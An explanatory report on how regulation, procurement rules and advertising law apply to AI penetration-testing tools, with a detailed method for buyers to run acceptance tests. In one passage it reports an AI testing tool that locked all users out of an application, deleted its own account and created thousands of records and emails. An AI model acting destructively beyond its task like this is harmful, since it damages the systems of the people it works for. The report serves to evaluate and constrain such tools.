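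The most important financial firms must also undergo threat-led penetration testing on their live systems, usually at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out who has to do this:

- systemically important banks
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years
- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and guarantee trades
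- the largest trading venues and insurers.

The authority in charge can exempt a firm if its importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and can add firms not on the list.

A small control team at the bank manages the test without telling the staff who defend its systems. An outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios based on likely attackers, and the bank picks at least three. The testers then have at least 12 weeks to reach the "flags". In this regulation, flags are objectives in the bank's real systems, not hidden strings. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.

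DORA and the delegated regulation require external testers to have insurance against misconduct and negligence, at least five references, and an independent report on how they manage the risks of testing. Testers must also either hold a certificate from an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each.

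An autonomous tool can't meet these requirements by itself, because they apply to people and the company that employs them. A vendor that only licenses software therefore can't act as the tester. But neither text prohibits a consultancy with a qualified team from using the same software. The ESAs call the EU's rules technology-neutral and say that AI can enhance simulated attacks "in addition to existing technical and staff capabilities".

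A bank can hire testers who do not meet all of the delegated regulation's criteria, but only in exceptional circumstances and with measures to reduce the added risk. This exception might help a new company with four references instead of five. It is unlikely to help a vendor that wants to run a test without people, because DORA's own requirements still apply.

The rules also restrict how freely an AI agent can act. The attack plan must list permitted and forbidden techniques and describe each expected route. The head of the control team and the authority's test managers must approve any later change to the target systems or flags, so an agent that finds a promising route through another system must wait for permission.

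### What the supervisor approves

The authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan. The bank must show the authority evidence of the testers' qualifications before signing a contract, and can't hire them if the authority considers them unqualified. During the attack phase, the testers report to the bank and the authority at least once a week.

If the test meets the requirements, the authority issues an attestation, which lets authorities in other EU countries recognise the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that if a large bank doesn't correct a breach of the rules, the ECB can end the test, order a new one or refuse the attestation. A voluntary test doesn't count towards a bank's legal obligation.

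An attestation confirms that the bank ran the test properly, but doesn't measure how well the testers performed. The testers' report is more informative, because it must list the flags they missed, the attacks that failed and any leg-ups they received. A vendor that claims its tool "passed" a threat-led test should be able to show which of the successful steps the tool performed, and whether it had help.

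Even this report can't provide an exploit-finding rate. If a bank has 20 serious flaws and 3 are enough to reach every flag, the testers can truthfully report complete success without having found the other 17.

### How threat-led testers use AI

CREST's November 2026 survey of threat-led testers covered 10 countries. None of the regulated providers that answered lets AI test autonomously, but Pogorelec reports that one commercial provider does. The most common use of AI in live work is reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Of the respondents, 65% expect AI to support at least 40% of their threat-led testing tasks within a year.

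Among providers that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% say it makes the imitation more accurate and realistic. This is the providers' own judgement, and a realistic attack can still miss most of a bank's flaws. According to 商傳媒, CREST's Nick Benson warns that a convincing AI-generated attack doesn't necessarily reflect a real threat or provide reliable assurance. In the same survey, 92% named checking AI's technical output as an essential skill for the coming year.

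According to Pogorelec, 92% of providers believe they need a client's explicit approval before sending its information to an outside AI service, and 62% selected autonomous testing as needing approval. The question asked which uses "most clearly" required approval, so the other 38% might still seek it before testing autonomously.

Requiring human approval changes a test of this kind by slowing the attack. If an agent has to wait an hour before each of ten steps, the bank's defenders get ten extra hours to notice it. CREST's report recommends recording such changes and considering how they affect the conclusions. A bank should therefore not assume that a closely supervised AI attack shows how its staff would cope with an unsupervised one.

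### Payment cards and US government cloud services

Companies that handle payment card data must follow PCI DSS, a standard that card companies enforce through contracts. Version 4.0.1 requires internal and external penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after significant changes. The tester must be qualified and organisationally independent, but doesn't need to be an assessor approved under the scheme. The company must fix exploitable flaws according to their risk, then repeat the test to confirm the fixes.

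PCI DSS doesn't prohibit AI tools, but the card industry's 2017 guidance describes a penetration test as a manual process that may include automated tools. An AI-written report can probably meet the requirement if a qualified person directed the test, checked its coverage and takes responsibility for the result. A report from a tool that ran unattended is much riskier, because the company's assessor could treat it as a vulnerability scan, which the standard requires separately.

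FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, is stricter about who does the testing. On its traditional route, an accredited assessment organisation tests the service before authorisation and every year afterwards. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance lists the kinds of attack to cover, such as phishing the provider's staff and using one customer's account to reach another's data. A tool that tests only the public website would leave out much of this. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been introducing a second route, called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and may give AI tools a larger role.

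| Rule | Minimum frequency | Who may test | What an AI tool can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, ordinary tests | Every year | Independent staff or outsiders | Much of the testing |
| DORA, threat-led tests | Usually every three years | A team that meets the criteria | Assist the team |
| PCI DSS | Every year and after significant changes | A qualified, independent tester | Assist, though unattended use is doubtful |
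| FedRAMP, traditional route | Every year | An accredited assessor | Assist the assessor |

Before the test, a buyer can ask its assessor to confirm in writing whether an AI-produced report will be acceptable. The assessor's acceptance would settle the compliance question, but it would not show whether the tool is good at finding flaws.

### Rules for US agencies that buy AI

The main US rules on buying AI are in M-25-22, a White House memorandum titled *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). According to National Law Review, it covers solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, 180 days after its publication. Agencies had until late December to update their purchasing policies.

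The memorandum requires solicitations and contracts to include terms on "performance validation and pre-award testing" and to restrict the use of non-public government data to train commercial AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement* adds that agencies need contract terms on monitoring after the award. These terms give an agency a basis to run a hidden test and repeat it when the vendor changes the model. But neither summary mentions a minimum detection rate, so an agency could include the required terms and still run a weak test on public challenges.

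Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, which can include systems affecting critical infrastructure, public safety or sensitive government information. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight among the requirements. A tool that drafts reports about an agency's public website probably doesn't qualify, but an agent that attacks the live controls of a dam might. The agency has to decide at the start of the purchase whether the tool is high-impact, because that affects what the vendor must provide.

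The OECD's database of AI policies still listed the memorandum in May 2026, when an analyst updated its entry, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026). The White House added a second memorandum, M-26-04, in December 2025. It requires contract terms on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models, which have little to do with finding flaws. The classified benchmark ordered in June 2026 is more relevant, but it assesses models rather than the products that agencies buy.

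### Evidence for advertising claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, such as "exploits 95% of known vulnerabilities", before they make it. A slogan like "the future of hacking" is not an objective claim. If an advertisement says that tests proved the 95% figure, the vendor must have tests that did so. A good result six months after the advertisement doesn't make the original claim lawful.

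The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from AI programs. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, but customers submitted marketing content. In testing, the model was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text.

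The FTC describes the 53% figure in two slightly different ways. Its analysis refers to AI-generated text, which would make the figure a detection rate that does not count false alarms, while an FTC announcement refers to general-purpose content. Either way, the result was far below the advertised 98%.

A hacking tool could fail in the same way. A vendor might solve 98% of a set of CTF challenges and advertise "98% of vulnerabilities exploited" to banks, whose systems are very different from those challenges.

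The final order was a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the approval to 28 August 2025. Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes a claim about its AI detection products, keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and report to the FTC. The order binds only Workado, and how much testing would be enough remains uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

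In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and other venues, of overstating how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless items. According to the complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. After the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half of the alarms were false. Evolv had advertised both reliable detection and few false alarms, but improving one made the other worse. Tools that look for software flaws often have the same tradeoff.

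Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms and savings on staff. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

### How far this protects a large buyer

The Evolv case shows that the FTC can act when the customers are institutions. But only some schools got the right to cancel, not the stadiums and hospitals that had also bought scanners. The FTC lists no refunds among the terms of the Workado order. A bank can complain to the FTC but can't sue a vendor under the FTC Act, and the agency pursues only a small share of doubtful claims.

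Large buyers may also find it harder to argue that an advertisement misled them. The FTC judges a claim by its likely effect on the audience it targets, and a bank's security team should know more about testing than a blogger who buys a text detector. Vendors still aren't allowed to invent figures, but a specialist might be expected to question an ambiguous claim such as "zero false positives".

EU law also prohibits misleading advertising aimed at businesses. Courts or authorities can require an advertiser to produce evidence for a factual claim, but each country organises its own enforcement.

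Warranty law gives the buyer a more direct remedy. In most US states, a seller's factual statement about goods can become an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain, even if nobody uses the word "warranty". This may not cover software that runs on the vendor's servers, which courts may treat as a service. Contracts also commonly state that they are the entire agreement and limit damages, for example to a year's fees. A bank that relied on a 95% rate in a brochure could then have little recourse if its own test shows 60%. Its position would be much stronger if the contract stated the rate and the test conditions.

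The US False Claims Act applies when the government is paying, so a private bank that spends its own money can't use it. A vendor may be liable if it knowingly makes a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus penalties. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which is useful because a vendor's engineers are often the only people who know that a test was rigged. In 2019, Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle claims that it had sold government buyers surveillance software with known security flaws.

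### A weak tool that breaks no rule

Suppose a bank has 20 flaws in the systems that handle card payments, and its AI tool finds 6. A qualified, independent tester supervises the tool and checks its report. The bank fixes all 6 flaws, and a second test confirms the repairs. Because the duty to repair a flaw begins only when somebody reports it, the bank may well have met the penetration testing requirements of PCI DSS and the yearly testing requirement of DORA with 14 flaws still in place.

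Regulators have decent reasons not to set a minimum detection rate. They would need a common set of targets, and vendors would tune their tools to those targets. Rules about testers and procedures also have the advantages of process certification described earlier.

DORA holds the bank responsible for choosing a suitable supplier, so if a criminal uses one of the other 14 flaws, the bank's supervisor can still ask why the bank trusted the tool. Results from a test on targets the vendor had never encountered would be a much better answer than a certificate or an advertised percentage.

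## An acceptance test that a buyer can run

A bank can produce such results before it signs a contract. Suppose a vendor advertises that its web testing tool "exploits 90% of vulnerabilities". To check this on software like its own, the bank needs a claim that a test could contradict, a version of the product that stays the same throughout the test, private targets, and reviewers who don't know which product made each finding.

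### Write the claim as a measurable sentence

The advertised claim doesn't specify which vulnerabilities it covers or how many attempts the tool gets, so the bank can ask the vendor to agree to a more exact version. For example, the claim could be that version 4.1, with the model and settings that customers receive, exploits at least 90% of the serious flaws planted in private web applications, and that at least 80% of its findings are real. The tool would get one run of up to eight hours per application, with two ordinary logins and no source code. If the vendor will agree only to 70%, the bank learns before any testing that the vendor won't commit to 90%.

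The bank should also write down the lowest rate at which it would still buy the tool, perhaps 60%. A tool that exploits 75% of the flaws would fall short of the vendor's claim but might still beat the bank's current yearly test. Setting both figures in advance stops a manager who likes the product from lowering them later.

### Freeze the product

The vendor should set up the tool, confirm the model, harness, safeguards and limits in writing, and then leave it alone.

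In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer describe a test of tools from Aikido and XBOW on two open-source web applications. Their consultancy, Doyensec, ran the test in March and April 2026, and Aikido paid for it. Both tools run on their vendors' servers, so Doyensec could not see which models they used. A bank awarding a contract can require vendors to disclose their models as a condition of bidding.

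*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for testing AI penetration testers, warns that a provider may update a hosted model while keeping its name, or point the name to a different model. It advises running competing products at the same time, or as close together as possible. Five of its six authors work at Ethiack, which sells an AI penetration tester, and the sixth is at the University of Notre Dame.

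### Build private targets

Doyensec used random numbers to pick its two applications from a list of 442, so neither vendor could influence the choice. A bank can do the same with a list of its own web applications. It might copy eight of them, replace the customer data with invented records, and plant five flaws in each.

Some of the planted flaws can be ones the bank has had before. If its developers once fixed a missing ownership check, the tester can undo the fix in the copy. Terra Security's *How To Evaluate AI-Assisted And AI-Driven Testing Systems And Tools* suggests varying familiar flaws, for example by renaming parameters or moving the weak point from the web address to a request header.

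Each flaw also needs a harmless look-alike. For example, the web shop could include a page that resembles the faulty order page but shows only a delivery status that the shop makes public. With 40 look-alikes, the bank can measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the tool reports as flaws.

The targets should be neither so easy that every tool succeeds nor so hard that every tool fails. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a result provides no evidence if good and bad systems are equally likely to produce it. The paper is about safety tests of AI models, but the same is true of a planted flaw that every tool finds.

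### Get permission and limit the damage

The owner's written permission should state the agreed scope and dates, and name a person who can stop the test at any hour. The company that hosts the copies may also have to agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites established standards for such work, including NIST SP 800-115 and the European TIBER-EU framework.

Doyensec's test shows why copies are safer than live systems. On Fider, a customer feedback portal, XBOW's tool changed the login settings so that nobody could log in, and later deleted its own test account. Doyensec had to remove more than 4,000 database entries, and the application sent over 4,800 emails. The tool had an administrator account, as XBOW's support staff had recommended, which made some of this damage possible. Its scan of the second application, Photoview, ran without interruption.

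A bank can redirect outgoing email to a dummy server, and it can restore every application after each run so that one tool's damage doesn't affect the next tool's results. It can also place an off-limits machine beside the targets and disqualify any tool that attacks it.

A few harmless runs provide little evidence about rare accidents. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1% rate of harm while keeping the risk of wrongly certifying a system below 5%. Eight applications with three runs each provide only 24. Safety therefore has to come mainly from technical limits, such as blocked addresses and accounts that cannot delete anything. Conde and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover destructive behaviour, although Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* accepts that safety may matter even more than performance.

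### Fix the scoring rules and match the findings

Before the first run, the bank decides what proof a finding needs, how to treat duplicates, and what happens if a tool crashes or can't log in. XBOW's tool did not support Google logins, so Doyensec let it use emailed codes. A bank whose applications all depend on Google logins might count the lack of support as a failure. Either rule is defensible if the bank sets it before knowing which product benefits.

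The next step is to match the findings to the planted flaws. In Conde and colleagues' protocol, an AI model compares every finding with every entry in a list of the planted flaws and marks all plausible matches. An algorithm then pairs findings with entries one to one, making as many pairs as possible. Any finding that had a plausible match but is left unpaired counts as a duplicate.

Suppose the web shop exposes strangers' data on both its order page and its invoice page. The tool reports that customers can read other people's records, which could match either flaw. A second finding names the order page. Matching the first finding to the order page would leave the second unmatched, so the algorithm matches the first to the invoice page and credits the tool with both flaws. This one-to-one matching prevents repeated reports from inflating the score, but it can give vague reports too much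 credit, because the tool may never have opened the invoice page. A bank should require evidence for the specific flaw before it allows a match.

The researchers checked the matching on 50 findings that people had already judged, and the model they chose made about one mistake. But they picked the model using the same 50 findings, so it may do worse on new ones. Ethiack offers the software for free, with a quick-start example that uses an OpenAI key. A bank that followed the example would send its secret answer list to an outside company. To keep the list private, the bank could use a locally hosted model or have people match the findings.

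### Let the answer list grow, but not the claim

Tools will also find real flaws that nobody planted. Conde and colleagues have experts periodically review the unmatched findings, add the real flaws to the list and score all the results again, so that these flaws don't count as false positives. One of their three test applications was an XBOW challenge built around a single flag, and its list now has 20 flaws.

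Adding newly confirmed flaws to the list can bias the comparison towards the tool that found them. Suppose two tools each find 30 of 40 planted flaws, and reviewers check only the first tool's unmatched findings. They confirm 10 new flaws and add them to the list. The first tool's rate rises from 75% to 80%, while the second's falls to 60% if it reported none of the new flaws. Reviewers should therefore check every product's unmatched findings. Testing the vendor's claim on the planted flaws alone is also simpler, with the extra flaws counted only towards precision and in a separate total.

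### Run each product several times beside a baseline

The bank also needs to know what the product adds to a general model. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, recommend comparing specialised tools with an ordinary coding agent that uses the same model. They ran three such agents on XBOW's 104 challenges, with a fresh random flag in each and a limit of $0.75 per challenge. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, solved 70 of them in each of two passes, for about $28 per pass.

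If a vendor's tool exploits 30 of the bank's flaws and a plain agent exploits 28, most of the tool's success probably comes from the model. The product may still be worth buying for its reports, support or safety controls. If the vendor won't name its model, the baseline can be the best agent the bank could run for the same money. Escape's *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* uses a similar baseline, Claude Opus 4.8 without Escape's harness.

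A tool can get the same total score on two runs while solving different challenges. Codex scored 70 twice, but it solved only 59 challenges both times and 81 at least once. Conde and colleagues ran each system three times and reported both the average run and the combined findings. Combining the runs nearly doubled the share of flaws found by Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its precision stayed fairly high. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false findings that its combined score on one application was worse than its average.

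A bank that plans to run the tool once a year should judge it by a single run. A bank that plans to run it monthly should also look at the combined results of several runs, including the extra findings its staff would have to check.

### Judge the findings blind and keep the logs

Reviewers may be more forgiving of a famous product or the one their manager prefers. The bank can avoid this by copying all findings into one format, removing the product names and shuffling the findings. Every reviewer should get findings from every product. Doyensec had different people collect and analyse the data, but it assigned each product's findings to a different researcher. A stricter reviewer could therefore have made one product look worse, although a second person checked the work.

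The number of confirmed findings can depend as much on who judges them as on the tool. Doyensec confirmed 17 of Aikido's 19 findings in Fider and 24 of XBOW's 25. Hacktron, another vendor, then scanned the same version and confirmed 27 of its own 31 findings. Strobes' *Autonomous Pentesting Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) claims 45 findings and no false positives. These totals don't establish a ranking, because Hacktron and Strobes judged their own work and may have counted one underlying mistake as several findings. Doyensec found that seven of XBOW's findings in Fider shared a single cause.

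If three systems each report six findings per application in every run, eight applications and three runs produce 432 findings. Reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would take 144 hours. Canaries and other automatic checks can confirm many of the planted flaws, which leaves reviewers more time for the other findings.

The bank should keep its own record of every command and all network traffic, which can reveal shortcuts and explain failures. *WebMaze* (2026), a study of decoys that divert AI scanners, measures how many pages with flaws a scanner reaches. If a tool missed flaws on ten pages and never opened seven of those pages, its main problem is exploring the application, which a longer run might fix. If it opened all ten, more time is less likely to help.

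### What 30 out of 40 means

Suppose the rules said in advance that the first run would decide the result, and the tool exploits 30 of the 40 planted flaws in that run. Its score is 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 59–87%, which excludes the vendor's claim of 90%. If the tool's true rate were 90%, it would score 75% or lower in only about one in 200 such tests.

That calculation assumes that the 40 flaws are independent, but five of them share each application. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives a standard correction for grouped data. If B is the number of flaws per application and ρ is the correlation between results in the same application, the effective number of flaws is

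n / (1 + ρ(B − 1)).

With a correlation of 0.2, the test gives about as much information as 22 independent flaws would, since 40 / (1 + 0.2 × 4) is about 22. That number would fall from 40 to eight as the correlation rose from zero to one.

Anglin also corrects for having few groups, which lowers the effective number to about 15. With the kind of interval that Anglin recommends for such data, the range becomes roughly 50–90%, which is just barely compatible with the vendor's claim. The tool also hasn't shown that it meets the bank's minimum of 60%. A fair conclusion is that the test casts doubt on the 90% claim without disproving it, and that the bank needs to test more applications before it decides.

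Spreading the same 40 flaws across 20 applications, two in each, would give a range of about 57–87%, which again excludes 90%.

### How many targets a comparison needs

It takes more targets to compare two products than to expose one exaggerated claim. Suppose one product's true rate is 80% and the other's is 60%. The bank wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one when the products are equal. If each product faces its own set of targets, the number needed per product is about

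(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78,

or roughly 80 independent targets. With five flaws per application and the same correlation of 0.2, this means about 144 flaws in 29 applications.

Testing both products on the same targets reduces the number of targets needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing results target by target, because many of the same tasks are usually easy or hard for both systems. If the products' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 40 independent targets are enough.

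Repeated runs also make the score more precise, but less so than new targets. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, running each task a second time reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Three runs on each of 40 flaws therefore give a less precise score than one run on each of 120.

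### Ethiack's comparison of its own product

Conde and colleagues' paper leaves out Ethiack's own agent, Hackian. *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* (Conde, 2026) added it in July, using the same 108 known flaws in three public applications. The table gives Hackian's lead over the next two systems in percentage points, averaged over three runs. All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6. F1 combines precision with the share of flaws found.

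| Compared with | F1 | Flaws found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +12.3 (p = 0.02) | +12.4 (p = 0.03) | +9.6 (p = 0.10) |
| PentAGI | +16.7 (p = 0.02) | +13.9 (p = 0.03) | +21.1 (p = 0.04) |

Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* concludes that Hackian's F1 lead "is not noise", which is probably right for the three applications tested. The p-values come from repeated runs on those same applications, so they don't indicate whether Hackian would lead on a fourth. The company also stresses an effect size of about 3, which is very large by convention. That figure is the lead divided by the variation between runs, which was only about four points, so it mostly shows that the lead was consistent.

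A bigger concern is that Ethiack knew the test well, since its staff spent a year developing the protocol and wrote the answer lists. Conde says the company wanted a way to evaluate its own agent, Hackian, so its developers may have improved the agent while measuring it on these applications. This would give Hackian an advantage even if nobody meant to tune it to the test.

Ethiack acknowledges that readers should distrust claims like "our agent wins on our benchmark", and replies that the protocol, targets and answer lists are public. Outsiders can therefore check the scoring, but publication doesn't remove Hackian's head start. A bank could remove it by applying the protocol to private applications, which makes the protocol more valuable to buyers than the ranking.

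### Cheaper versions

At $4,000 per scan, the price in Doyensec's test, scanning eight applications three times each would cost $96,000 per product. Some vendors charge far less. Hacktron put the cost of its Fider scan at $350. A vendor may also waive the fee to win a contract, provided it does so on the same terms as its competitors.

A small buyer can start with two applications. theartificialq's *Agentic AI pentesting with Strix* (2026) describes a private test lab with a simple home-made blog and a well-known application with a published flaw. The author withholds the details so that the lab stays usable. If the buyer plants ten flaws in a lab like this, a tool that finds two has a confidence interval of about 3–56%, which is enough to reject a claim that it finds 90% of flaws. A tool that finds nine has an interval of about 55–100%, so this test can't confirm that a tool is excellent.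 These intervals again assume that the flaws are independent, which is optimistic with only two applications.

Several buyers can share a larger test. If ten banks each contribute three applications with five flaws per application, the pool has 150 flaws, equivalent to about 83 independent ones if the correlation within each application is 0.2. At $4,000 per scan, three runs on all 30 applications would cost $360,000 per product, or $36,000 per bank. Hacktron argues that the only real way to judge vendors is to test them side by side on the same target, but that almost no buyer can afford to do so. Sharing the cost partly solves this problem.

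Pooling means that more people know the secrets. An average over ten banks may also hide a tool's weakness on one bank's unusual systems, so each bank should see separate results for its own applications. The banks should make their buying decisions independently, because an agreement to reject a vendor could lead to a boycott claim like the one NSS Labs brought.

A regulator could hold the targets and repeat the test every year. It would have the authority to keep vendors from choosing the tasks, and small firms could use the results without paying for a test. But buyers might treat a good score as official approval, and a mistake in the test would mislead the whole market. The regulator could reduce the risk that buyers treat the score as approval by publishing it with its date, conditions and margin of error, and without a pass mark.

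### Vendors' objections

Vendors can fairly object that planted flaws differ from natural ones. The bank can reduce this problem by restoring old flaws from its own records and by separately reporting any unplanted flaws the tool finds. The objection is weaker from a vendor that advertises its score on artificial CTF challenges.

A vendor may also say that its product needs time to adapt to the bank's systems. The bank can provide a practice application with the same login system but different flaws. It can then test the adapted product, as long as the contract includes the adaptation.

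A good tool can easily fail a small test through bad luck. If the bank required the lower end of the interval to be at least 80%, a tool would need to exploit at least 38 of 40 flaws. A tool with a true rate of 90% would do that only about 22% of the time. The bank can use more targets or set a less demanding rule, but it should calculate a good tool's chance of passing before it announces the rule.

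Vendors may insist on cutting their private instructions to the model from any log they share, but they have little reason to hide the commands their tool sent to the bank's own machines.

### Contract terms

The contract should let the bank test the product at any time on systems it owns, with its ordinary account, and without telling the vendor what the targets contain. It should also let the bank share the results with supervisors, auditors and other buyers. The vendor can have ten working days to point out mistakes and add a reply, but no veto. Aikido had the right to decide whether Doyensec's report appeared in full or only in part. Aikido writes that independent research is only worth commissioning "if you publish what you get", but it had done well in the test, so readers can't know what it would have done with a bad result.

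The vendor should give 30 days' notice before it changes the model, harness, safeguards or spending limit. For urgent security fixes, or changes a model provider makes without warning, it should tell the bank as soon as it finds out. The bank also needs to repeat a small part of the test on fresh targets every few months, because the vendor may not notice every change.

The contract needs to define "retest," which in penetration testing normally means checking whether the customer has repaired the reported flaws. Aikido told Doyensec that customers could have unlimited retests for 90 days, and XBOW appeared to offer one within 30 days. Results age quickly, so the bank also needs the right to measure the tool's exploit-finding rate again, at the vendor's expense if the vendor has changed the product. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, for example, reports new tests with recent models only a month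 after the company's first comparison, because the earlier experiments were already a few months old.

The no-retention clause should cover the bank's code and findings as well as the test records, and set a fixed date for deletion. The bank should keep its own copy for as long as an auditor might ask why it chose the product.

Remedies should depend on what the tool misses. Doyensec noticed that Aikido appeared to offer a guarantee for tests that produce no high or critical finding. Such a guarantee doesn't compensate a customer whose report lists one serious flaw but misses ten others. It also gives a vendor a reason to exaggerate severity, and Doyensec lowered many of the severity ratings from both products.

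A better clause sets a minimum exploit-finding rate on fresh planted flaws and lets the bank leave with a refund of unused fees if the tool falls below it in two consecutive tests on different targets. If the minimum is 75% and each test has 40 independent flaws, a tool with a true rate of 80% will fail a single test about one time in six, but will fail two in a row only about one time in 40. After the first failure, the vendor should have to investigate and pay for the second test, while the bank uses another tool or a human tester for its most important systems.
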